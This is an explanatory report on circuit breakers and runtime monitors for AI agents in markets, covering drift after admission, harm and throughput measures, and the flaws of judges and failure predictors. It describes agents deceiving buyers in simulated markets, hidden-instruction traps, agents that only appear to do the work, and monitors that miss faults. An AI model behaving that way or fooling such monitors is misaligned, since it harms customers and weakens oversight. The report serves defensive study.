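# Circuit breakers for AI agents in markets: how to build them, and whether they cut harm without cutting throughput

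## What a circuit breaker does after an agent has been admitted

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by choosing its own steps. It can search, write, call other software and, if its owner allows it, spend money. In an agent market, these programs take on paid work, trade, or buy services from one another. Most designs for these markets begin with admission, a check that an agent must pass before it can take part. A circuit breaker is an automatic rule, applied after admission and from outside the agent, that restricts or stops the agent or the whole market when a monitored quantity crosses a limit.

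Agent markets have begun to appear commercially. In June 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched one in which agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). In *Diagon* (2026), an experimental testbed for agent labour markets, an agent posts a task on an open market. Other agents read the description, the reward and the poster's reputation, then submit sealed bids, each with a price and a written proposal. A person could not follow all the deals in a busy market. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, point out that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so real-time human oversight will often be impossible and safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

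### One agent, from admission to trip

Suppose a platform assigns bookkeeping tasks from small shops to agents from a dozen firms. One firm applies with an agent that pays supplier invoices. To decide whether to admit it, the platform gives the agent 200 old invoices, some forged, and checks whether it sends the right sum to the right account and refuses the forgeries. The agent passes, and the platform lets it pay invoices of up to $500 each. For three weeks it pays about sixty a day without trouble.

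The owner installs a faster model because the platform pays per finished invoice. The new version copies the bank details off the invoice but no longer checks them against the shop's list of suppliers, so the agent now pays forged invoices along with real ones. The owner meant no harm, but the agent has drifted, meaning its behaviour has changed since admission in a way that makes the admission result a poor guide to what it does now.

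The platform also has a runtime monitor, software that observes agents as they work and scores or flags what they do. The monitor counts how many of this agent's last hundred payments went to accounts missing from the shop's list. One or two is normal, since suppliers sometimes change banks. The operator has set the limit at five. The count is one when the update goes in, and the forty-first payment after the update brings it to five. The breaker then trips, which means the platform assigns the agent no new invoices and disables its payment key until a person has looked at the four new payments.

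One of the payments went to a real supplier with a new bank, and the other three went to fraudsters. The detection delay, the number of payments between the start of drift and the trip, was forty-one. Nineteen invoices, most of them genuine, remain in the agent's queue for Monday and now wait or go to another agent. The rule would also have stopped an unchanged agent that happened to pay five suppliers with new banks within a hundred payments. A trip against an agent that was behaving acceptably is a false trip.

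### Why passing the admission check is not enough

The admission test in this story was sound, but it measured the agent as it was three weeks earlier, on invoices the platform had picked. A certificate describes past behaviour, so the owner's update was enough to make it out of date.

An agent's behaviour can also drift when its owner changes nothing, because its inputs change. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes traps in which attackers hide instructions in web pages or shared databases, and an agent retrieves the text as ordinary information and then follows them. An agent can pass every test and encounter its first trap a month later. Its behaviour may also shift in response to changes in how other agents in the market behave.

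Tomašev and colleagues warn that a careful agent may lose business to a careless one, because safety checks add computing costs and slow an agent down. A firm therefore has a financial reason to run its full checks during admission and reduce them later. Tomašev and colleagues propose making baseline safety a condition of entry, tying each agent's identity to a legal owner, and recertifying agents periodically as the tests improve. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) formalises the general problem that a finite assessment cannot by itself provide assurance about behaviour after the assessment ends.

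One response, which *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) develops in detail, is to let an agent's certificate lose validity over time. An audit scores each agent between 0 and 1 on how well it keeps to constraints, resists fabricated information, and behaves under pressure in ethical dilemmas. The weakest result sets the agent's tier, so strength in one area cannot make up for failure in another. The tier determines what the agent may do, from pre-approved small tasks at the bottom to hiring sub-agents and modifying itself near the top, and each tier has a budget ceiling.

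The scores then decay. If *R* is the certified score and *t* the time since certification, the effective score is

*R*<sub>eff</sub> = *R* · e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>

where λ is a decay rate that the operator chooses. Take λ = 0.01 per day, for illustration. An agent that scored 0.90 on its weakest dimension, in a tier that requires 0.60, keeps its place for about forty days and must then pass a new audit or drop down. Baxi describes this decay as slow at first and faster later, but the formula has it the other way round: the score loses about 0.009 on the first day and 0.006 on the fortieth. An operator who wants to trust fresh certificates fully for a while needs a different curve.

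In addition to the decay, an agent faces a spot-audit at each time step with probability 1 − e<sup>−μ*s*</sup>, where *s* is the time since its last audit and μ is larger for higher tiers. An agent that fails drops immediately to the tier its new scores support. Any change to the agent's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, also voids the certificate.

This last rule would have caught Monday's update if the platform could verify which weights the agent was running. A rewritten instruction or a new style of forgery leaves the weights unchanged, so the rule would miss it and only an audit could catch it. With μ = 0.01 per day, an agent that starts to drift just after one audit has about an even chance of working eleven more days before the next. At sixty payments a day, that is 660 payments, compared with forty-one in the story above. Both figures rest on invented settings. An operator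 could audit more often, but Baxi concedes that the full set of tests is expensive to run.

In the meantime, only the passage of time, an audit or a change of weights can move the agent to a different tier. Breaking a contract brings a penalty but does not affect the tier. The budget ceiling limits the damage somewhat, but it caps only the total penalties on the contracts an agent holds at any one moment. A drifted agent that finishes one bad job and takes the next can therefore run up losses well past the ceiling. Decay also demotes unchanged agents just as quickly as drifted ones. How these effects balance out is unknown, because the paper is pure theory and Baxi lists simulation or a pilot as work still to do.

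### Monitoring, gating and breaking

Between audits, an operator lacks a response to what the agent is doing, and a monitor alone does not provide one. The count of strange accounts could have climbed to fifty, and the agent would have kept paying unless a person or a rule acted on that count.

A gate checks a single action before it commits, meaning before it takes effect outside the system in a way that may not be fully reversible. On the bookkeeping platform, a gate would compare the account number with the shop's list before the money left and hold any payment that did not match. It would have held all four of Monday's strange payments, including the genuine one. It would not have stopped the agent from processing more invoices, however many it got wrong.

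A circuit breaker restricts what an agent may do next. It can respond to a pattern across many actions, which a gate that checks one payment at a time will miss. For example, a hundred payments of $490 each pass a $500 cap, though they total $49,000. However, *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), a study of risk controls for fleets of agents, observes that a breaker that counts losses registers a loss only after the irreversible effect has committed. The restriction need not be total, and Tomašev and colleagues propose a graded set of responses.

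*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "circuit breakers" in a different sense from this report, for a method that alters a model's internal representations to interrupt harmful output.

### The software pattern and the exchange halt

The idea reached agent markets from two places. One is software engineering, where circuit breakers sit between programs that depend on each other over a network. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularizing the pattern, and explains the problem it solves. When a program calls a service on another machine and the service hangs, the caller waits. If many callers wait at once, they use up memory and connections, and the failure spreads to healthy systems. A circuit breaker is a small piece of code wrapped around the call that counts failures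 and, past a threshold, refuses to make the call.

Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes a breaker with three states. The states are named after those of an electrical circuit, which carries current when closed and stops it when open, so "closed" is the normal working state.

- **Closed.** Calls go through, and the breaker counts recent failures. In default settings that Microsoft (2025) lists for .NET developers, the breaker trips if 10% of calls fail within a 30-second window, provided the window holds at least 100 calls.
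- **Open.** Every call fails immediately, without an attempt, while a timer runs. The default is five seconds.
- **Half-open.** The breaker lets a limited number of trial calls through. If they succeed, it closes and the failure count starts again from zero. If any of them fails, it opens again and the timer restarts.

The half-open state also keeps everyone from returning at once and swamping a recovering service. Fowler and Microsoft both recommend letting staff trip or reset the breaker by hand.

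The three states carry over easily to an agent market. A closed breaker lets the agent take tasks as usual, an open one gives it none, and a half-open one gives it a few small tasks under close watch. Some of the assumptions behind the states carry over less well. A crashed service produces an error or a time-out almost at once, whereas a payment to the wrong account may come to light only when a supplier complains a week later. An overloaded service often recovers if callers leave it alone for a few seconds, but an agent with a careless new model will be just as careless after the pause, so for agents a repair or a review matters more than the timer.

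The other source is the stock exchange halt, introduced after the October 1987 crash. A presidential commission called for "circuit-breaker mechanisms", as the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988) reported, and cross-market halts were adopted in 1988, according to the US securities regulator, the SEC (1998). Under the current rules in the SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a one-day fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index before 3:25 p.m. stops trading across the market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% stops it for the rest of the day.

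### Why less harm can mean less work

A platform's throughput is the acceptable work or trade it completes in a given time. A breaker can reduce it even when it trips for a good reason. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a database split across three machines by customer name. The machine for A to H becomes overloaded while the other two work normally. If the breaker treats the whole database as down, it cuts off customers such as Jane and Tracy, whose requests would have succeeded. If it treats the database as up, it has no effect. He concludes that breakers turn partial failures into complete ones in systems designed to fail partially.

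Agents can also fail at only part of their work. After its update, the invoice agent still handled genuine invoices correctly, and these made up most of its work, but the breaker stopped everything. A breaker that covered every agent from the same firm would have stopped even more good work. Setting a lower limit also stops bad work sooner at the risk of stopping good work. With a limit of three, the breaker would have tripped two strange payments earlier on Monday. But the normal count is one or two, so the same limit would have stopped honest agents whenever a couple of suppliers happened to change banks.

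Reducing harm conflicts only partly with maintaining throughput, because payments to fraudsters were never acceptable work. If other agents on the platform have spare time, they can process the genuine invoices and the market loses very little. It may even gain, because the drifted agent no longer takes jobs that a sound one would have done properly. If every other agent is busy, or the invoices are urgent, the market does lose useful work. The operator therefore has to work out how to build a breaker whose reduction in harm outweighs the useful work lost, and whether any design can reduce harm without cutting throughput at all.

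## Measuring harmful allocation and throughput

An operator should define harm and throughput before switching a breaker on, because reasonable definitions can give opposite answers about whether it reduces harm without cutting throughput. An allocation is a task, good or sum of money that the market assigns to an agent, and it is harmful if the agent then causes harm with it.

### Three measures of harm

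Suppose a market completes *N* tasks in a given period. Let *h*<sub>*i*</sub> equal 1 if task *i* caused harm and 0 if it did not, and let *l*<sub>*i*</sub> be the money lost on it. Then

- the harmful count is *H* = Σ *h*<sub>*i*</sub>
- the harmful share is *H* / *N*
- the value lost is *V* = Σ *h*<sub>*i*</sub> *l*<sub>*i*</sub>

The count of harmful tasks falls whenever the market shrinks, and it would reach zero if an operator switched off every agent. The share of tasks that are harmful corrects for market size, but it stays constant when trade and the number of harmful tasks both double. Neither measure reflects severity, since ten misdirected payments of $5 raise both more than one of $400 does, even though they lose less money. The value lost reflects severity if the operator measures it on a set date, because refunds and reversals may keep reducing it for weeks. The residual loss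 is what remains after every refund, reversal or repair.

In a simulated marketplace for second-hand goods, the count and the share moved in opposite directions. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents list, haggle over and sell items for users. It first ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each with 100 agents on a single model. For each test run, it copied one of these markets, switched 20 of the agents to one of five test models, and continued for seven more days. The 20 agents received ordinary instructions alone, with added sales targets and deadlines, or with added orders to exploit other traders. Testing every combination of market, model and instructions took 45 runs.

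The table shows the share of the tested sellers' agreed deals that went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated.

| Tested model | Ordinary instructions | Deadlines | Orders to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 11.7% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 17.4% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 14.3% | 31.1% |
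| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 13.8% | 33.4% |

With deadlines, the share of deals that went bad fell from 15.4% to 13.8%, but the number rose from 141 to 150 because the sellers agreed 1,084 deals instead of 916. The fall in the share is small enough to be chance. An operator who reported only the share would have claimed an improvement in a week when more deals went bad.

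### Completed work and acceptable work

If *T* is the length of the period, throughput is

*G* = (*N* − *H*) / *T*

All completed work, *N* / *T*, is easier to measure because the platform already logs completions, but it counts harmful tasks as output. In the BazaarBench runs, the platform recorded 1,257 completed deals under ordinary instructions and 1,350 under orders to exploit. The researchers excluded every deal in which the buyer had inspected an item that was unavailable or overstated, assuming a real buyer would have refused it. That left 1,025 and 913 deals, respectively, so orders to exploit raised completed work by 7% but reduced acceptable work by 11%.

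The assumption matters because most of these buyers never saw the defect: the simulated inspection returned the quality stored with the listing. A stricter count would also exclude deals linked to any other failure the researchers tracked, such as a leaked phone number. Of the deals agreed under ordinary instructions, the platform counts 86% as completed, 70% remain after applying the inspection rule, and only 31% are free of every tracked failure.

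Earnings are also an unreliable measure of output. Simulated weekly earnings rose from $20 per tested agent under ordinary instructions to $33 under instructions to exploit, mostly through sales of items the sellers never held. The rise depends on how the researchers treat a few extreme cost records, but a platform that relied on commission could easily mistake such fraud for growth.

Engineers who run large web services also separate useful work from total work. At Amazon, Yanacek writes in *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, "throughput" means all the requests sent to a server, and "goodput" means those it answers without error and soon enough for the client to use the answer. Throughput as defined above is closer to his goodput, and an operator should likewise leave out tasks finished after their deadline. Yanacek also warns against including refused requests in measures of speed.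 A service that rejects 60% of its traffic can show an excellent median response time because rejections take almost no time.

Tasks also differ in size, so a simple count can misstate throughput. Google's *Handling Overload* reports that its engineers learned from experience not to model capacity as queries per second, because one query can need far more resources than another. Similarly, a breaker that made agents switch from preparing month-end accounts to processing single invoices would raise the task count even though less work was getting done. Weighting each task by its price or usual working time reduces this problem.

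*G* should be reported alongside the acceptable work done by sound agents, meaning those that have not drifted. A market can maintain its total even when the breaker suspends sound agents, because others take over their tasks. Customers notice nothing, but the owners of the suspended agents lose income.

### An invented market of 100 agents

All the numbers in this example are invented. A market has 100 agents, each of which does 10 tasks an hour and can do up to 11. Of the agents, 95 are sound and cause harm in 1% of their tasks, and 5 have drifted and cause harm in 40%. The sound agents produce 9.5 harmful tasks an hour and the drifted ones produce 20, for a total of 29.5 harmful tasks out of 1,000 an hour.

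A breaker now removes 4 of the 5 drifted agents and, by mistake, 2% of the 95 sound ones, which is 1.9 agents when averaged over many hours. That leaves 93.1 sound agents and 1 drifted one.

| Case | Completed per hour | Harmful | Harmful share | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No breaker | 1,000 | 29.5 | 2.95% | 970.5 |
| Breaker, agents can take 11 tasks | 1,000 | 14.1 | 1.4% | 985.9 |
| Breaker, agents can take only 10 | 941 | 13.3 | 1.4% | 927.7 |
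| Breaker removes 20% of sound agents, the rest can take 11 | 847 | 12.8 | 1.5% | 834.2 |

If the remaining agents can use their spare capacity, each handles about 10.6 tasks an hour. Completed work stays at 1,000 tasks an hour, harm falls by half, and acceptable work rises by about 15 tasks an hour.

Without spare capacity, completed work falls by 5.9% and acceptable work by 4.4%, or about 43 acceptable tasks an hour. False trips account for 19 of those. The other 24 are tasks the drifted agents would have done properly, since they still get 60% of their work right. A more accurate breaker could save the 19, but saving the 24 would require restricting drifted agents only in the part of their work that had gone wrong.

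In the last row, the breaker removes 19 sound agents, and even with all spare capacity in use, the market completes only 847 tasks. Compared with the breaker that removes 2%, it prevents about one more harmful task an hour but loses about 152 acceptable ones. The harmful share rises slightly because the one remaining drifted agent makes up a larger part of a smaller market.

### When a breaker costs no throughput

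Completed work holds up as long as the remaining agents can meet demand:

*c* · [(1 − *f*) · *S* + *R*] ≥ *Q*

Here *c* is the most tasks an agent can do per hour, *S* the number of sound agents, *f* the fraction of them that the breaker removes, *R* the number of drifted agents it leaves in place, and *Q* the number of tasks that arrive per hour. With the invented numbers, the breaker can remove about 5.4% of the sound agents, or five of them, before completed work falls. Acceptable work stays above its old level until *f* passes about 6.8%, because up to that point fewer tasks are lost than harmful ones are prevented.

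The spare capacity has to be in sound agents. A drifted agent may well be the one that is free, for example because its owner has installed a faster but more careless model. A platform that hands each stalled task to whichever agent is free would then send it more work. Spare capacity also costs money. Amazon accepts that cost, and Yanacek explains that the company's services keep enough in reserve to lose an entire group of data centres without slowing down.

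The inequality leaves out the time needed to reassign tasks. The breaker in the example removes agents that were doing 59 tasks an hour. If the platform needs 20 minutes to reassign their work, about 20 tasks pile up, and the remaining agents, with room for 35 extra tasks an hour, need another 34 minutes to clear them. Nothing is lost if the tasks can wait. But customers may repost stalled tasks, and Yanacek describes how such retries can keep a service overloaded by multiplying demand.

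False trips matter most when the market has little spare capacity. At Amazon, a false positive is a request that a service refuses when it has the capacity to handle it, and teams try to keep the rate at zero. If the rate is regularly above zero, they take it as a sign that the protection is too sensitive or that some machines really are overloaded.

### What an hourly average hides

Suppose demand in the invented market alternates between 900 tasks in one hour and 1,100 in the next, so the average is still 1,000. Before the breaker acts, 100 agents can do 1,100 tasks an hour, just enough for the busy hours. Afterwards capacity falls to 1,035, so 65 tasks, or 5.9%, go undone in every busy hour. A calculation based on average demand would show no loss, because 1,035 is more than 1,000.

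How much this matters depends on whether the tasks can wait. The next quiet hour has room for 135 more tasks, so month-end bookkeeping would only finish late, but a trade or an urgent payment might be worthless by then. AWS recommends that services reject some requests during short spikes in load, which keeps goodput steady. A market could similarly refuse 65 tasks immediately, so that their owners could go elsewhere, and finish the other 1,035 on time.

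False trips can come in bursts too. If the breaker removes no sound agents in nine hours out of ten and 20% of them in the tenth, its average false-trip rate is still 2%. In the tenth hour the market completes only 847 tasks, and 153 customers are not served. Trips might cluster like this when many agents share a model or a data source and all change their behaviour on the same day.

The length of the test also affects the result. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) reports that in simulated sessions, one set of trading controls reduced volume by 14% over 12 minutes and by 75% over an hour. An operator should therefore publish the worst hour next to the average, and test for longer than any restriction lasts.

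### How a task gets labelled harmful

The invented market came with a list of harmful tasks, but a real operator has to compile one from records, complaints, or the judgment of people or models.

Wang and colleagues combine records with a model's judgment. They look for six types of failure:

- **Overstated quality.** A seller lists an item as being in better condition than the inventory shows.
- **Unowned item.** A seller lists something it does not have.
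- **Overcommitment.** A seller promises one item to several buyers.
- **Premature closing.** A party tries to confirm a deal before the inspection or the delivery date.
- **Privacy.** A party shares or asks for personal details, or tries to move payment off the platform.
- **Unverified trust.** A party claims a reputation that its profile does not support.

The study determines the first three from inventory and transaction records, once a listing or promise has reached the market. GPT-5 judges the others from messages and events using a written rubric, except for photos, where the records show whether the sender chose privacy protection. When people relabelled 200 of GPT-5's judgments, they agreed with 94%. However, GPT-5 could see which model and instructions each agent had, which may have biased its judgments. The judging cost about $6,500 at list prices, or roughly 80 cents for each deal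 the study evaluates.

Labels based on records are more reliable, but few real platforms have records as good as the simulator's. The simulator stores the owner and condition of every phone, whereas a platform for second-hand goods usually has only what the seller claims.

The operator must also decide how far a failure has to go before it counts. Wang and colleagues track each failure through five stages: the agent's recorded reasoning, the attempt, its arrival in the market, another agent's response, and the final effect. In the market run on GPT-5.5, agents attempted 2,052 privacy failures, and 49 took full effect. Attempts give early warning and final effects measure damage, so a report that mixes them is hard to interpret. Intent is a poor basis for counting either. When given ordinary instructions, GPT-5.4-mini listed 22 items it did not own. It listed the same number when ordered to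 exploit, and it never considered in its recorded reasoning whether it owned them.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A model judge can miss most of the harm. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged none, while a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. The worst of the missed defects spanned several turns. In one, the agent lost track of an order after the customer asked about caffeine.

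The judging model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but its scoring sheet had no category for lost orders or skipped confirmations. It filed nearly all of these notes under "brand voice", and the gate did not use the scores. The study covers a single company's agent, and its test conversations contain more long, tangled orders than real traffic would. Human labels are also incomplete. Two people who checked the same 80 conversations found 15 and 9 defects, with only 8 in common.

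If the operator knows how often a judge errs, simple algebra corrects the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a 1978 formula for medical screening tests. Written for harm, it is

true share = (*m* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

where *m* is the share of tasks that the judge flags, *a* the fraction of harmful tasks it flags, and *b* the fraction of acceptable tasks it passes.

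In the invented market, the true share of harmful tasks is 2.95%, but a judge with *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.95 flags 7.5% of tasks, because the acceptable tasks it wrongly flags outnumber the harmful ones it catches. After the breaker acts, the true share falls to 1.4% and the flagged share to 6.2%. Harm fell by about half, but the uncorrected figures show a drop of only a sixth. If harm were common, the same judge would report too little of it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also charts how this error depends on the true share.

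The correction needs good estimates of *a* and *b*, which require human labels. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, estimating the 2.95% to within half a percentage point would require people to check roughly 9,500 acceptable tasks just to measure the judge's false alarms precisely enough. Checking about 4,400 random tasks by hand, without a judge, would be as precise. A judge is therefore more useful for tracking change when harm is rare. Dividing the drop in flagged tasks by *a* + *b* − 1 gives the true drop, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Zhang and colleagues point out that no formula can correct the results of a gate that flags nothing, because those results contain no signal.

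### Probabilities instead of verdicts

A yes-or-no label discards the judge's uncertainty. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, keep it by giving each interaction a probability *p* of being beneficial. Their simulation framework, SWARM, first computes a score *v* between −1 and 1. Progress on the task makes up 40% of the score. The absence of rework, the absence of rejections and tool misuse, and the other party's engagement make up 20% each. A standard S-shaped curve then turns the score into a probability:

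*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−2*v*</sup>)

Toxicity, their measure of harm, is the average of 1 − *p* over the set *A* of accepted interactions:

toxicity = (1 / |*A*|) · Σ<sub>*i* ∈ *A*</sub> (1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Toxicity measures a harmful share, so it can fall while the total amount of harm grows. Summing 1 − *p* without dividing gives the expected number of harmful cases. Multiplying each term by the size of the possible harm before summing gives the expected loss.

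These figures depend on the accuracy of *p*, which the paper acknowledges nobody has calibrated against human labels. Because *v* stays between −1 and 1, the formula limits *p* to between about 0.12 and 0.88, so even a flawless market would show a toxicity of about 0.12. Yet the paper reports an average *p* of 0.098 for adversarial agents at these settings, which is below the formula's minimum. Toxicity ranges only from 0.30 to 0.33 across the breaker limits tested, and without calibration it is hard to tell how many harmful tasks that difference represents.

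The weights also leave only a narrow gap between agents that do the job and agents that only appear to. An agent that makes no progress but avoids rework and complaints and keeps the other party fully engaged scores 0.6, which gives a *p* of 0.77. An honest agent that matches it on those three measures and has progress of 0.8, which is typical for honest agents in the simulation, gets a *p* of 0.86.

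Graded scores can still reveal a slow decline that pass-or-fail tests miss. Aiersilan and Savitt describe a simulated agent that cut its costs by 98% and kept passing every pass-or-fail test, while probability-based measures showed its quality falling. To use such scores to count harm, an operator would have to check by hand whether about 80% of the tasks scored 0.8 turned out well.

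## Choosing signals that show an agent has drifted

Many harms are labeled only after a supplier complains or a reviewer reads the record. A breaker has to act sooner, so it relies on a signal, a quantity that changes when the agent drifts and that the operator can measure while the agent works. The bookkeeping platform counted payments to accounts that were not on the shop's list. It could have chosen many other signals, each of which would miss some kinds of drift.

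### What each kind of signal can miss

| Signal | On the bookkeeping platform | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Failed payments, disputes from suppliers | Harm that looks like success until someone complains |
| Conduct | List look-ups, spending, messages sent | Harm done through ordinary steps |
| A model's judgment | A score for the record of each invoice | Faults outside its scoring sheet, falsified records |
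| Market-level measures | Share of all payments that reach one account | One drifted agent among many |

Of these signals, outcomes are the closest to harm, but they can take time to appear. All of the invoice agent's payments went through on Monday, so a count of failed payments would have stayed at zero, and disputes would have started about a week later. Outcomes also depend on the work, so an agent that moves from printed invoices to handwritten ones may fail more often even though the agent hasn't changed.

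An agent's conduct can reveal drift earlier. The agent looked up the supplier list for every invoice until the update, then stopped. Counting look-ups would have shown the change on the first invoice, forty payments before the breaker tripped. However, the count would fall just as sharply after a harmless change, such as the owner having the agent load the list once each morning.

Spending is convenient to monitor because the platform already records it, but on its own it can miss drift. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) treats an agent's resource use, its bill and its risk as independent quantities. An agent that uses few tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) can do as much damage as one that uses many. The drifted invoice agent probably became cheaper to run because it skipped a step, so an alarm triggered only by high spending would not have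 gone off.

A model that reads the agent's record can detect things that no counter measures, such as a letter from a supplier in Leeds that lists a bank account in another country. It can also miss whole classes of fault, as the quality gate for the Singapore ordering agent did.

An operator needs to monitor both individual agents and the market as a whole, because each kind of signal can miss problems that the other would show. Suppose 100 agents each pay one invoice to the same new account. Each agent's payment count rises by one, which is normal, so no breaker that tracks those counts trips, but a count by recipient would reach 100. A market average can also hide drift, because one drifted agent among 100 barely changes it.

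### Why error rates misread agents

Breakers for web services mostly count errors and time-outs. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) describes a production platform that applied such breakers to agents that write, test and repair software. The study draws on a log of 147 incidents across 81 runs. In one incident, an agent assigned to verify other agents' work made the same tool call 54 times in 11 minutes. Every call succeeded, so the error rate stayed at zero, and the loop ended only when a person killed the run.

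Three assumptions built into web-service tools don't hold for agents. Repeating a request can be unsafe, because a repeated payment goes out twice. Slowness doesn't necessarily indicate failure, since an agent that takes an hour may simply have a long job. Dropping a request costs money, because an agent stopped halfway has already used tokens that somebody must pay for.

The platform now looks for a lack of progress instead. It intervenes after four identical tool calls, or after four turns in which the agent neither learns anything new nor changes anything. (A turn is one step in which the agent acts and sees the result.) Rereading a file counts as progress only if its contents have changed.

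Progress signals also failed in their own ways. One stall detector compared successive repair attempts by the name of the failing check. That name stays the same whether the agent has fixed four defects or none, so the detector flagged a stall on the third attempt every time. In one run, the number of working components fell from six to three. The breaker stopped work on the leading component just after the agent had gone from a crash to five failing tests, then to two.

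From such cases, Shaikh and colleagues derive a rule that a breaker should act only on evidence that is

- **able to move**, unlike the name of the failing check
- **attributable** to the agent it counts against. On this platform, a fault in two components once sent five back for repair, and agents damaged working code in the other three.
- **repeatable**, so that checking the same work under the same conditions gives the same result. If two checks disagree, the platform sets the evidence aside.

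The invoice platform's count of strange accounts can move, since each payment to one raises it. It is attributable only while the shop keeps its list up to date. If the shop forgets to add five new suppliers, the count rises whichever agent serves the shop. The count is repeatable if the platform saves the version of the list it used. Scores from a model are less repeatable, because a model can give the same record different scores. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) averages five scores per check for some of its monitors.

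An operator can test a signal by deliberately reintroducing the fault it should detect. The platform's team did this with its own safeguards and deleted two that no fault could trigger. On the bookkeeping platform, an operator could run a similar test by feeding forged invoices to a test agent that skips the supplier list and checking whether the count rises.

In twelve of the incidents, the platform's checks blocked correct work. One agent spent 107 turns without getting an edit accepted because the rules barred it from reading the file that contained the defect. The team that built the platform diagnosed its failures, and the study had no comparison group. It therefore shows how signals go wrong, but not how often they do or how much the repairs helped.

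### Telling a hard task from a failing run

An operator could also use a monitor that reads the beginning of a run and predicts whether the run will fail. Researchers usually grade these monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failing run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect ranking. Published values are often between 0.85 and 0.94.

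In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) suspected that these scores came partly from recognising hard tasks. They give the example of two programming tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor could assign each run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, without using any data from the run itself.

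There are ten failing runs and ten successful ones, which makes 100 pairs to compare:

- In 81 pairs, the failing run comes from the hard task and the successful one from the easy task, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and tie, which earns 9 points.
- In one pair, the failing run comes from the easy task and the successful one from the hard task, so the ranking is wrong.

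The AUROC across both tasks is high, at (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, but within either task it is exactly 0.5, because the predictor gives all ten attempts the same score.

In general,

*A*<sub>pooled</sub> = *w* · *A*<sub>within</sub> + (1 − *w*) · *A*<sub>cross</sub>

where *w* is the share of pairs in which the same model attempted the same task, *A*<sub>within</sub> the AUROC on those pairs, and *A*<sub>cross</sub> the AUROC on all the others. In the Django example, *w* is 0.18. In the large collections of runs that the researchers examined, it is below 0.0007, so the pooled score says almost nothing about whether a monitor can tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

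The data came from four public collections in which agents had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. Three contain only programming tasks, and the fourth, LiveClawBench, covers ten domains.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 83% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 52% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 58% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 10,000 | 500 | 2 | not reported |

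As a benchmark, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a "difficulty oracle", which works like the Django predictor and uses only each task's failure rate. On the SWE-agent collection, they compared it with a monitor that used the first few turns of each run.

| What the predictor saw | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task's failure rate | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
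| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The oracle easily beats the monitor by the usual measure, though an operator could never use it to decide which run to stop. Other early monitors did little better within a task, with early scores mostly between 0.50 and 0.55. They included a rebuilt version of one published system, other systems run as released, and probes trained on the internal activity of two models.

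The signal was stronger later in a run and clearer for weaker models. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, AUROC within a task was 0.832 for the weakest model but only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than ability, so this is only an association. If it holds as agents improve, early warnings will become less useful.

Testing can also overstate how well a monitor works. Some researchers score a monitor on the first quarter of each run, but nobody knows where that quarter ends until the run is over. The cutoff depends on the run's total length, which itself helps predict failure, so the test uses information that isn't available during a live run. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replaced the quarter mark with a fixed number of turns, the rebuilt system's AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.57.

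### When stopping a run early pays

The researchers replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to find out whether such monitors are still worth acting on. At each step, a policy picks a task and draws one of that task's recorded runs at random. The run's tokens count against the budget, and the policy keeps the result. The policy's score is the number of different tasks solved before the budget runs out.

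One policy took the tasks in turn. Another chose the task with the best chance of success per token, estimated from a different model's results. A third stopped runs after five turns if a monitor rated them as likely failures, so those runs used no more tokens.

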